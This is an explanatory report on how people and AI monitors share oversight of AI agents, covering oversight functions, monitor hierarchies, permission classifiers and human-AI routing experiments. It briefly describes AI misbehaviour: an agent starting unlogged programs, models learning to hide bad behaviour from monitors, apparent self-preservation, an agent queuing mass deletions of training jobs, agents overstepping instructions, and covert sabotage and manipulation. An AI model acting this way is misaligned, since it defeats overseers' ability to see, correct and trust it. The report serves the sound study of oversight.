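# Human and AI Oversight of AI Systems: Who Does What as Capability Grows

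## What oversight of an AI system consists of

Oversight of an AI system means checking what the system produces and does, and acting on what the check finds. The overseer can be a person, such as an editor who reads a chatbot's draft before publication, or a radiologist who rechecks a scan that software has marked as clear. The overseer can also be another AI system, and this is becoming more common because AI systems now carry out long tasks at a volume and speed that people struggle to follow. In many arrangements, a person writes the rules, an AI model reads everything, and another person reviews only the cases the model flags.

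*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when its risks call for it. The paper is partly a response to the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Because oversight must be deliberate, someone has to hold the role and be trained for it, so a colleague who happens to notice a mistake doesn't qualify. Technology can support the overseer. Oversight succeeds to the extent that it makes harm rarer or milder, and a person's presence alone doesn't count as success. The paper warns that a badly designed arrangement can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it.

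### Six functions in one example

Monitoring and intervening cover several kinds of work, and whether AI can take over oversight depends a good deal on which part is meant. It helps to distinguish six functions: setting the standard, observing, judging, intervening, checking the overseers, and answering for the result. Overseeing a company's coding agent involves all six. (An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor.) Suppose an online shop asks its agent to fix a bug that charges some customers twice.

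Before the agent starts, someone has to set the standard for its work. The head of engineering decides that the agent may edit the payment code and run the tests, that it may not touch the live customer database, and that deleting a failing test doesn't count as fixing the bug. Some of these rules go into written instructions and some into access permissions. Others go unwritten until the agent does something nobody had thought to forbid.

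While the agent works, the company observes it. Software saves a transcript, a record of what the agent did and said during the task, sometimes including its written reasoning. Observing does not include judging whether anything in the record is good or bad. It can fail, usually for mundane reasons. For example, if the agent starts a second program whose activity nobody logs, the rest of the oversight process has no record of what that program did.

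Judging means comparing the record with the standard. Here the overseer must judge whether the new code stops the double charge without breaking refunds, and whether the agent stayed within its permissions and reported honestly which tests it ran. An agent can do well on one of these questions and badly on the other, so an overseer who is good at judging one may be no help with the other.

Someone or something must then be able to intervene. The company can block a command before it runs, reject a code change or undo it later, withdraw the agent's credentials, or replace the model. Gaube and colleagues note that intervention requires both the understanding to recognise that action is necessary and the means to take it. An engineer who is alerted only after the database is gone understands the problem but has no means to prevent the loss.

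Human and AI reviewers both make mistakes, so the company needs to check their work too. It can slip in code changes with known faults and count how many get through, and it can also have a senior engineer reread a sample of what the reviewers approved. Without checks like these, a week with no reported problems could mean that the agent behaved well or that the reviewers missed the problems.

The last part of oversight is answering for the result. If the double charges recur, someone has to refund the customers, explain the failure to the bank, and bear the consequences if the explanation is poor. An AI system could draft the explanation, but it can't pay the refunds with its own money or lose a job over a poor explanation.

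One person rarely does all six. Gaube and colleagues describe at least three layers of oversight, with examples from medicine. A radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient in real time; a system designer watches performance across many patients and eventually retrains the model; a compliance officer orders that retraining based on patient reports. The layers catch different faults. Unfair treatment of one group of patients, for instance, may become obvious only across a month of cases.

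### "Control" and "oversight"

Authors disagree about what to call these activities. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) reserves "control" for operational measures that prevent failures before or during a system's operation. It uses "oversight" mostly for detecting and repairing failures afterwards, together with policy and governance, and "supervision" as the umbrella term. By these definitions, the permission that locks the coding agent out of the customer database is control, and a review of last week's code changes is oversight. The paper separates control from oversight because laws and standards often use the two words interchangeably, which makes it hard to design a system that meets the requirements or to tell whether an existing one does.

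The distinction between oversight and control, though, depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a person at the end who rejects faulty goods. If the line and the inspector are two systems, the inspector is overseeing the line. If they are one system, the inspector is part of how it controls itself. An AI model that can halt an agent in the middle of a task raises the same difficulty, and such models are central to the subject. This report therefore uses "oversight" in a broad sense, closer to that of Gaube and colleagues, which includes stopping a bad action as well as finding and correcting one. "AI control" is a narrower research term. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI, uses it for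 measures that limit the damage even if the model knowingly acts against its developer's intent.

### When oversight happens

Oversight can take place during training, in testing before release, while the system is in use, and in the investigation after an incident. During training, raters, who can be people or AI models, score or compare the model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards whatever scored well. The model also picks up the raters' errors, so if they keep preferring confident wrong answers, it will end up giving them. Raters also score outputs in testing, where their scores help the developer decide whether to release the model.

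Once the system is in use, monitors do much of the checking. A monitor is an AI model that reads an agent's transcript, during or after the task, and flags what looks wrong. Shah, Irpan and colleagues propose a hierarchy in which a cheap monitor checks everything and passes the most suspicious or unclear cases to a more capable and more expensive one. Passing a flagged case to a stronger checker or to a person is called escalation.

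How much a monitor can catch depends partly on what the transcript contains. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study of how easily overseers can follow today's models, found that monitors that read an agent's written reasoning outperform monitors that see only its actions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, recommends monitoring written reasoning but notes that this method, like every known oversight method, misses some misbehaviour. It adds that future development choices could make the method less effective.

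Google DeepMind's safety team is working on all four points. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes research on helping weak overseers give good feedback to strong systems in training, and an automated auditing tool, Gram, that tests whether a model is inclined to sabotage. The team has also helped build monitors into agents that Google uses internally. When a model behaves suspiciously, the team uses what it calls model forensics to investigate whether the behaviour came from malign intent. In one case, a model seemed to be trying to preserve itself, and the investigators traced its behaviour to ambiguous instructions.

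Good oversight at one point doesn't remove the need for it at the others. A model whose training feedback was flawless may still behave badly in situations unlike those in its training. A developer also can't simply use the same tool at every point. Shah, Irpan and colleagues suggest that developers may want to avoid training a model on its monitor's judgments, because the model could learn to hide the bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

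### Where the idea came from, and its two names

The research programme began with the problem that people have too little time to check everything an AI system does. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, called this problem "scalable oversight" and illustrated it with a robot that cleans an office. Ideally its user would spend a few hours inspecting each result, but nobody can do that for every training example, so the robot has to learn from quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible. It can pass that check by sweeping the mess under the rug. The paper proposed combining a few careful evaluations with many quick ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, then showed one way to do this. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a video game,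 and picked the better clip. A reward model learned to predict their choices. If its predicted rewards for clip A add up to *a* and those for clip B to *b*, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*). The reward model then scored the agent's behaviour in place of the person. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

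*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed recursive reward modelling for tasks whose results a person can't assess unaided. People train an agent on simple tasks, use it to help them evaluate the next agent on harder ones, and repeat the process. Someone judging an AI-written fantasy novel, for example, would have AI helpers to summarise the plot and check the grammar. The scheme relies on results being easier to evaluate than to produce, and the person does a smaller share of the evaluating in each round. It was an open question whether the helpers' mistakes would accumulate from round to round. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) cut the human share much more abruptly. Earlier systems had typically needed tens of thousands of human preference labels, but these researchers at Anthropic used about ten written principles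 to train a model to be harmless. A model criticised and revised its own answers according to the principles. A model then used the same principles to pick the better of two answers, and those picks supplied the training signal. People still provided the labels for helpfulness. In terms of the six functions, people set the standard for harmlessness and AI did nearly all of the judging. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that this could make decisions less transparent.

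Over the same years, the meaning of "scalable oversight" changed. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Giving the supervisors unlimited time wouldn't necessarily solve that problem. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) defines it as weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones, a definition that no longer includes people.

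Google DeepMind's researchers prefer the term "amplified oversight" to "scalable oversight". Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, explain that "scalable" can suggest covering many situations, as in monitoring, whereas they are concerned with the quality of supervision in any single situation. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) give the same reason in *Human-AI Complementarity*. The goal is feedback as good as a person would give if they understood every reason behind the system's output and could reflect on it without limit. Shah, Irpan and colleagues illustrate the approach with an AI-written contract several thousand pages long. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify it, but if a second AI points to a possible flaw in a few lines, a lawyer can quickly judge whether it is real.

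The distinction between quantity and difficulty is useful because success with one is weak evidence of success with the other. A monitor that reads a million easy transcripts has dealt with quantity, while the lawyer with the contract needs help with difficulty. Below, "scalable oversight" and "amplified oversight" both refer to methods that use AI to help people supervise AI whose work they could not reliably judge alone.

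### Three claims that need different evidence

People who favour sharing oversight with AI often treat three claims as one: that AI already performs some oversight functions, that its share must grow as systems become more capable, and that some functions should stay with people. Someone can accept any one of these and doubt the other two.

Whether AI already does part of the job depends on what developers run today and how well it performs. The record is fairly clear that AI does some of the observing and routine judging. Developers used AI feedback to train a harmless assistant in 2022, and AI monitors now watch agents inside Google. There is little evidence that AI does the harder kind of judging. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress on scalable oversight in limited scenarios but no documented case of a frontier AI company using such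 protocols in production. Even where a developer does run a monitor, that alone doesn't show how much the monitor misses.

The claim that AI's share of oversight must grow is a forecast. Shah, Irpan and colleagues base it on their expectation that AI capability won't stop at the human level. They argue that supervision gets harder as the gap between system and overseer widens, and harder still at machine scale and speed, so they don't rely on human overseers alone for sufficiently powerful systems. Direct evidence would come from measuring how much people's accuracy falls as the systems they judge improve, and how much of it AI help restores. Engels and colleagues offer less direct evidence. They model how likely oversight is to succeed when the overseer and the system differ in ability, and apply the model to four games, including debate and finding backdoors in code. Their work addresses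 how a capability gap affects oversight in general, but because they define the problem as AI supervising AI, it leaves open how well a human overseer would do.

The claim that AI must help oversee AI would be weaker if someone showed that people can keep up by other means, such as better sampling or tighter limits on what systems may do. Little research seems to have tried this, and *Comprehension Audits* reports no known literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output. Evidence that AI overseers are unreliable would also weaken the claim. Bai and colleagues made their hopes for AI supervision conditional on the supervisor remaining as capable as the system it supervises and staying aligned with people's goals. If either condition fails, the need for more oversight is no reason to expect that AI can supply it.

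Whether some functions should stay with people is a question of values that test results can only partly answer. If the reason for keeping a human judge is that people currently judge more accurately than AI, that reason no longer holds once AI overtakes them. Other reasons don't depend on who is more accurate. In the online discussion of *Human-AI Complementarity*, Sophie Bridgers argued on behalf of the research team that people are by definition the source of information about human values, so an AI system's standard can't count as aligned unless people endorse it. A commenter accepted that premise but argued that the AI might not need to consult people directly. He wrote that a committee reviewing an AI's proposal is a physical system, so an AI good enough at predicting such systems could rely on its prediction of the committee's response. Bridgers replied that people would have to help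 establish that the predictions were accurate, and probably do so again later, because values change and systems drift.

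## Why people alone fall behind, and how much AI already does

The case for bringing AI into oversight starts from a shortage of human attention, which has four causes: AI systems produce a lot of work, a single piece of it can be very long, the systems act faster than people react, and some of the work is too difficult for the people checking it. Arguments for AI oversight often fail to distinguish these causes. The distinction matters because hiring more reviewers would help a lot with volume but much less with difficulty.

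### Volume, length, speed and difficulty

A person reading 250 words a minute needs about 50 hours to read a transcript of one million tokens. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that language models process, and each averages about three quarters of an English word, so the transcript is about 750,000 words long. If a company runs a thousand agents and each produces one such transcript a week, reading them all takes 50,000 hours, which is full-time work for 1,250 people. If each agent produces one every day, the company needs 8,750 readers.

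The estimate could be too high or too low, because reviewers can skim much of a transcript, such as file listings, but take longer to check code than to read prose. Reviewers can also read only a sample. Thirteen people could read ten of the thousand weekly transcripts, which might be enough to notice a fault that most of the agents share. But if only one transcript records a serious incident, a random sample of ten has a 1% chance of including it.

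Real volumes can be much larger than this. Goryachev (2026) describes Anthropic's search for cases in which its models had got into outside companies' systems during security tests. A first review of 141,000 transcripts missed an incident that the company found when it re-scanned about 481 million. At one minute per transcript, people would have needed about 8 million hours for the second search, or some 4,000 working years. In *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, Wheatley (2026) notes that agents now delegate dozens of tasks to sub-agents, so a single request can also start many agents.

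Of the reasons people fall behind, volume is the one that extra staff would most clearly fix, but the number of staff required makes this difficult. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Assigning a person to watch each agent in real time would therefore take six times as many people as the company already employed. Even non-technical employees would spend half their working week reading if they read everything their agents produced.

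Long transcripts are a separate problem because a fault may become visible only when someone connects steps that are far apart. Suppose the online shop's coding agent copies customer records into a temporary folder on Monday, for a legitimate test, and publishes that folder on Thursday. Reviewers who each read one day of the transcript could all approve their part. More reviewers can finish the reading sooner, but someone still has to put the parts together. Tasks are also getting longer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in March 2024 its best model could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes, and that two years later a successor could complete 12-hour tasks. Those are human working times, so they are only a loose guide to transcript length.

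Speed matters when an action can do damage before anyone responds. At Anthropic, an agent once tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of chips. An automated check flagged the commands before they ran. A review of the transcript that evening would have come too late. More staff help only if one of them is watching at that moment, or if the agent has to wait for someone to check the action.

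Hiring more reviewers helps least when the work is too difficult for them to judge. If a reviewer can't tell whether a proof or a security patch is sound, ten more reviewers with the same training probably can't either. Experts can help until the work becomes too difficult for them as well. There is limited direct evidence that this has already happened. Anthropic took 129 moments from its researchers' sessions with Claude where the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked its models what they would have done next. The strongest model's suggestion was rated better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. This doesn't show that the model has better judgement in general, because Anthropic had picked moments where the researcher's choice had room for improvement, and another Claude model did the rating. But it does suggest that oversight is harder because people about to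 make a poor choice are badly placed to recognise a better suggestion.

A system can also far outperform people at a task whose results people can still check easily. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a small training program. By April 2026 a model averaged a 52-fold speed-up, while a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the program four times faster. Yet anyone can check the result by timing the program and running the correctness tests. A task's difficulty hinders oversight only when no such test exists or the test omits something important.

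### What AI overseers do in 2026

AI already does much of the routine checking of agents. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes it as common for a language model to review an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) calls AI monitors the main oversight of the agents that developers run internally. The most detailed published figures cover coding agents, so they are a poor guide to other fields, though software accounts for nearly half of the actions agents take through Anthropic's public interface, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

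Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high acceptance rate doesn't by itself show that users were careless. But Anthropic suspects that many were approving commands by reflex. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, which suggests that they could be critical when a question seemed worth their attention.

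Auto mode gives these decisions to an AI classifier. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead unchecked, and so do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, which first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking. If the decision is to block, the classifier checks the action again, reasoning step by step. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, this second check cut the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless actions blocked) from 8.5% to 0.4%. But it also raised the miss rate (the share of dangerous actions let through) from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions.

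A blocked agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval each time. If no user is present, it stops instead.

Anthropic also compared the classifier with people by inserting one clearly dangerous command into the permission requests of each of 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier stopped 89% of the same ones. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so the experiment is better evidence about casual clicking than about careful review. Anthropic had earlier written that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

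OpenAI has a similar arrangement for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a restricted environment where the agent can edit certain files and run local commands. The other 720 needed permission to go outside it. A separate reviewing agent approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of those seven cases, and the other three went to the user.

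People therefore saw 0.03% of the actions, all of which the AI reviewer had already rejected. If any of the 713 approvals was a mistake, the user could not catch it before the action ran. The proportions vary with the kind of work and the sandbox settings, but by April 2026 this mode already accounted for most of the tokens used in the Codex desktop app inside OpenAI.

AI also reviews finished code. Trębacz (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, reported that a model checks every code change that OpenAI's developers propose internally, and that over 80% of the developers' reactions were positive. Developers can only react to the comments they receive, so we learn little from this about the bugs the model misses. Anthropic, which uses Claude to review proposed changes before they enter its codebase, has a figure that comes closer to measuring those. It looked back at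 bugs that engineers had missed and that later caused incidents on claude.ai, and found that such a review would have caught about a third of them.

Developers seem to publish less about how much of the grading during training is now done by AI. Constitutional AI established AI grading as a training method in 2022, but it doesn't show how much developers rely on it today. AI graders are easier to find in evaluation. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026. A Claude model decides which sessions count as successes, so any blind spot in that model affects how the company sees its own progress.

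Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, users typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. People are also shifting some of their effort from doing the work to managing the agents that do it. Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, relays an Anthropic figure that "meta work" rose from 10% to 22% of the company's agent sessions in six months. Anthropic's term includes managing other agents, building monitors and checking output. The share of sessions can't be converted into staff hours, since a session may occupy a person for a minute or an afternoon.

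### Could developers choose to need less oversight?

None of this shows that people had to fall behind. A developer could run fifty agents at once instead of a thousand, break long tasks into stages that one person can follow, make the agents wait for approval, and give them only work that its staff know how to judge. On this view, human attention is short because of how developers choose to deploy agents, and AI overseers are a way of avoiding that choice.

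Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) support part of this objection in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that current agent designs hinder human oversight, and that builders rarely ask whether adequate oversight of a system is possible at all. Users are told to double-check the output but get almost none of the tools they need to do so. The paper proposes designing agents around the overseer's needs. This is a milder demand than deploying fewer agents, but it also treats the shortage as something developers can change.

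The OpenAI snapshot also supports the objection. The sandbox, an ordinary technical restriction, made individual approval unnecessary for 93% of the actions, and the AI reviewer handled the remaining 7%. In that example, limiting what the agent could do saved far more human attention than adding an AI judge did. The saving depends on the quality of the sandbox, however, and Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but laborious, because each new capability needs configuring and any task that requires network access breaks the isolation. Users also evade restrictions that annoy them. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. That is a better reason to design limits people will tolerate than to abandon limits, since the developer decides whether such a mode exists.

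Developers mainly reply that a company that slows down alone loses ground to rivals that don't. Wheatley reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. Anthropic then published its figures on AI-led research and the oversight of agents in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and added that it would expect them to shift under such coordination. This concedes much of the objection. Competition may explain why no single company holds back, but an agreement or law that bound all of them could change the incentive. Competitive pressure also doesn't affect the question of whether AI overseers do the job well.

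A more ordinary reply is that human oversight is expensive. At $40 an hour, having a person read a million-token transcript once costs $2,000, before anybody has fixed anything. Holding back on AI also means forgoing work. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes to Anthropic's systems that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, although keen adopters may already have been more productive. Whether human oversight is worth the money and the lost work depends on how much harm it prevents and who would suffer that harm, and the company saving the money is often not the one at risk.

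Limiting agents so that people can keep up sacrifices the most when the work is too difficult for people to judge. Running fewer agents would reduce the volume, and making them wait for approval would deal with speed, but agents could still do the same kinds of work. Restricting agents to work that people can judge unaided rules out whole categories of work, including some for which a more capable system would be most useful. A society might still decide to accept that, at least until it had better ways of checking, but the objection that limits sacrifice too much is stronger here than when the loss is a somewhat slower coding agent.

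A final reply is that attackers can use fast agents too, so a defender who waits for a person to approve every step may respond too late. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme for finding weaknesses in important software, a model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, and patching them became the slow step. This is a strong case for letting AI search at full speed, but a weaker one for letting it install patches unsupervised, because a bad patch can take down the system it was meant to protect. Neither argument applies to ordinary deadlines, such as when an online shop wants its payment code fixed by Friday.

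## Combining human and AI verdicts on the same cases

An AI can judge the same cases as a human overseer instead of replacing them. If the two make different mistakes, their combined verdicts could be more accurate than either's alone, which researchers call complementarity. This is a demanding standard because a team that is more accurate than the person but not the AI doesn't meet it. If accuracy were all that mattered, using the AI alone would be better than using such a team.

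The two main ways to combine human and AI judges are routing and assistance. Routing sends each case to whichever judge seems more likely to be right. Assistance gives a person AI-generated material, such as evidence, criticism or a suggested verdict, before they make the decision. A system can do both by routing cases where the AI's verdict is uncertain to people and assisting them with AI material.

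### How much a second judge can add

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) defines the opportunity as the share of cases where the human is right and the AI is wrong, and the risk as the share where the AI is right and the human is wrong. In all other cases, both are right or both are wrong, so it makes no difference whose verdict counts.

Suppose the online shop has people and an AI model review the same 1,000 code changes. Both are right about 600 of them, only the AI is right about 200, only the people are right about 80, and both are wrong about 120. The AI's accuracy is 80% and the people's is 68%. The opportunity, the share of cases where only the people are right, is 8%. The risk, the share where only the AI is right, is 20%.

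A perfect router picks the right verdict whenever either judge has it, so it fails only on the 120 changes that everyone got wrong:

accuracy of a perfect router = AI accuracy + opportunity = 80% + 8% = 88%

Starting from the people's accuracy and adding the risk gives the same total, 68% + 20%. The router therefore beats the AI by the opportunity and beats the people by the risk, and its gain over whichever judge is better is the smaller of the two:

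gain over the better single judge = min(opportunity, risk) = 8 points

A real router makes mistakes. Choosing the human verdict gains a case when only the humans are right and loses one when only the AI is right. If the shop sent every case to its human reviewers, it would gain all 8 points of opportunity but lose 20 points to risk.

Adding human verdicts to an AI's can raise accuracy by at most the AI's error rate, because people can only help in cases the AI got wrong. If the AI is right 90% of the time, people can add at most 10 percentage points, and if it is right 99% of the time, they can add at most one. They would reach that limit only if they were right about every case the AI misjudges. The limit shrinks as the AI improves, even if human judgement stays the same.

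This limit is a less useful measure of the value of human review when some errors matter far more than others. If one code change in a thousand steals customer data, an AI that approves everything is 99.9% accurate. Human review could raise accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, but catching that one change is the reason for having a review. It makes more sense to apply the formulas to the harmful changes alone, where the AI's error rate is 100% and the opportunity could be just as large.

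How much of the limit is within reach depends on whether the judges err on the same cases. Shi and colleagues express this as:

opportunity = human accuracy × AI error rate − excess joint error

The excess joint error is how much more often both judges are wrong than they would be if their mistakes were unrelated. In the shop's case, both would have been wrong 6.4% of the time (32% × 20%) if their mistakes were unrelated. They were actually both wrong 12% of the time, and this excess of 5.6 points reduces the opportunity from 13.6% to 8%.

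*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) derives a limit on how correlated two judges' errors can be before combining their verdicts by confidence stops helping. For judges who are each right 80% of the time, the correlation must be below 0.8. The limit falls as the judges improve, and is close to zero when they are nearly perfect. The paper gives the example of two radiologists who may gain nothing from consulting each other because they trained at the same institution and use the same rules of thumb.

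Routing also discards one verdict in every case. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) notes that most theoretical work concerns systems that hand cases to a human, and instead studies how to merge the human and machine judgements when both are available. The experiments below mostly use routing, which saves human effort when the router can decide before a person reviews the case.

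### Routing fact-checks by the AI's confidence

The clearest success so far comes from fact-checking. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind took 1,918 sentences from answers that the Gemini chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority label as correct.

The AI judge was a version of Gemini that the researchers had trained for the task. It split a sentence into separate factual claims, searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence, dropped the badly formatted runs and took the majority verdict. They used the share of runs that agreed with the majority as the AI's confidence, which could range from 50% to 100% because there were two possible verdicts.

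The researchers recruited 475 human judges online, screening them for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. A single person's rating was right 75.1% of the time. Taking the majority of the five or six ratings each sentence received raised this to 80.6%, still well below the AI's 87.7%. The researchers then accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used the human majority otherwise. This combination was right 89.3% of the time, better than the AI or the human majority alone.

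The AI's confidence was 62% or lower on only 280 sentences, so the whole gain must come from these. The AI was right on 60.5% of them and the human majority on 71.3%. That is a difference of 280 × (0.713 − 0.605), or about 30 sentences, which is 1.6 percentage points of the 1,918 total. People were less accurate than the AI overall but more accurate on the sentences where its confidence was low.

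Routing also reduced the human work, since people had to judge only 15% of the sentences. But those 280 sentences still needed about 1,540 ratings. At the experiment's average pace of 25 ratings an hour, that is about 60 hours of work, or two hours for each extra correct verdict. That much work might be reasonable for checking answers that will train or evaluate a model, but not for checking every sentence a chatbot writes.

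The 89.3% is probably slightly too high, because the researchers picked the 62% threshold from among those that worked best on these same sentences and didn't test it on a separate set. However, routing beat the AI alone at a range of thresholds below 74%, so the gain doesn't depend on choosing exactly 62%. The gain does require the AI's confidence to be a good indicator of its accuracy, as it was here.

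### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues next asked whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was unsure of, even though it was less accurate than people on those sentences. They tested nine forms of assistance, each with a separate group of raters, and compared them with a group that had no help.

One group saw only the AI's web searches and their results. Another also saw the quotations the AI had selected as evidence. Six groups saw different combinations that included the AI's reasoning, its verdict or its confidence. The last group saw a one-round debate consisting of two complete write-ups in favor of opposite verdicts.

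Only the search results with selected evidence clearly helped. Raters who saw them were right 73.3% of the time on the 280 sentences, compared with 67.3% for unaided raters. These figures are for individual ratings, so they are lower than the majority figures. The debate group scored 64.9%, and the rest scored too close to the unaided group to show a clear difference.

Splitting the sentences by whether the AI's own verdict was right helps explain why. When the AI was right, evidence raised the raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, they scored 64.0% with evidence and 61.5% without, a difference that could be chance. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right, scoring 86%. But their overall score was 69.8%, which implies they scored only about 45% when the AI was wrong. This is over-reliance, which means accepting a wrong AI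 verdict when one's own judgement would have been better.

A verdict helps or harms depending on whether it is correct, and the AI was wrong on four in ten of these sentences. A quotation from a reliable website can be useful even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it. Raters who saw only the evidence still had to reach their own conclusion.

The harm from showing verdicts is better established than the benefit of showing evidence. The benefit had a p-value of 0.023 and was the best of nine comparisons. If none of the nine forms of assistance had any effect, at least one would look that different from the unaided group up to about a fifth of the time. The benefit was no longer statistically significant among raters who could double their hourly pay by being accurate. This bonus did not make raters less likely to follow wrong verdicts.

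To get enough ratings for a majority vote, the researchers repeated the evidence experiment with more people. The majority was now right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, compared with 60.5% for the AI, a gain of about 67 sentences. Routing those 280 sentences to the evidence-assisted raters raised accuracy on the full set to 91.3%, 3.5 points higher than the AI alone.

Evidence may not account for all of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%. The repeat was open to everyone who had taken part earlier, while the unaided ratings it was compared with came from the first wave. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice could have contributed, and their third wave suggests that it did. By then, an unaided rater's average accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Routing cases to these practised raters scored 90.3% without assistance and 90.5% with evidence.

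Showing practised raters the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, reduced their accuracy on the 280 sentences to 70.0%, compared with 74.1% unaided. Routing still helped in this wave, but assistance, which had earlier helped the same pool of raters, was now useless or harmful. A developer who tests an assistant on novices and then gives it to experienced reviewers could therefore lower their accuracy without noticing.

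### Routing on harder and more varied tasks

Fact-checking single sentences is a small part of oversight. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried the same approach on nine collections of questions covering expert knowledge, factual search, long documents, reasoning puzzles and deception. For the deception tasks, people and the AI read transcripts and decided whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. In some transcripts, a chatbot posing as a tutor tried to get its user to click a suspicious link.

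The researchers left one collection out of the routing tests because the AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, did so well on it. On the remaining 952 test questions, the AI alone scored 68.9% and the majority of three human raters scored 49.9%. The best routing rules scored 69.3%, which is 0.4 points, or about four questions, better than the AI alone. The researchers estimate that a study of this size had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect this small, so the result is compatible with no gain.

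The opportunity was 8.9%, so a perfect router would have scored roughly 78%. Most of that opportunity went unused because the AI's confidence was a poor guide to where people would do better. On the deception tasks, a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one only about half the time, which is no better than chance. Rescaling the scores can correct consistent overconfidence, but it can't help when right and wrong answers get similar scores.

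The router could not identify which deception cases to send to people. This is a serious problem for oversight, because people had the most to add on some of these tasks. They tended to recognise social manipulation and everyday fraud, while the AI was better at spotting technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine operations. On the transcripts with the covert tutor, people did slightly better than the AI, at 83.3% to 81.7%.

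Shi and colleagues ran a larger test on tasks closer to real oversight, collecting 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. The tasks included judging whether a chatbot had lied, whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, and whether an agent was secretly sabotaging its task. Human committees of three scored 62.5%, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 65.3%. The committees alone were right on 12.7% of items and Sonnet alone on 15.5%, so a router that always picked whichever was right would have scored 78.0%.

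The tests of routing covered 260 configurations, which varied the task, the measure of confidence and the pairing of people with a model. Even with the best-performing rule for each configuration chosen after the results were known, routing averaged 0.3 points below the better single judge. Routing did help modestly in some configurations. Across the 3,163 items held back for testing, choosing between Sonnet and unaided people by which was more self-consistent raised accuracy from 67.0% to 67.9%. A perfect router would have reached 79.1%.

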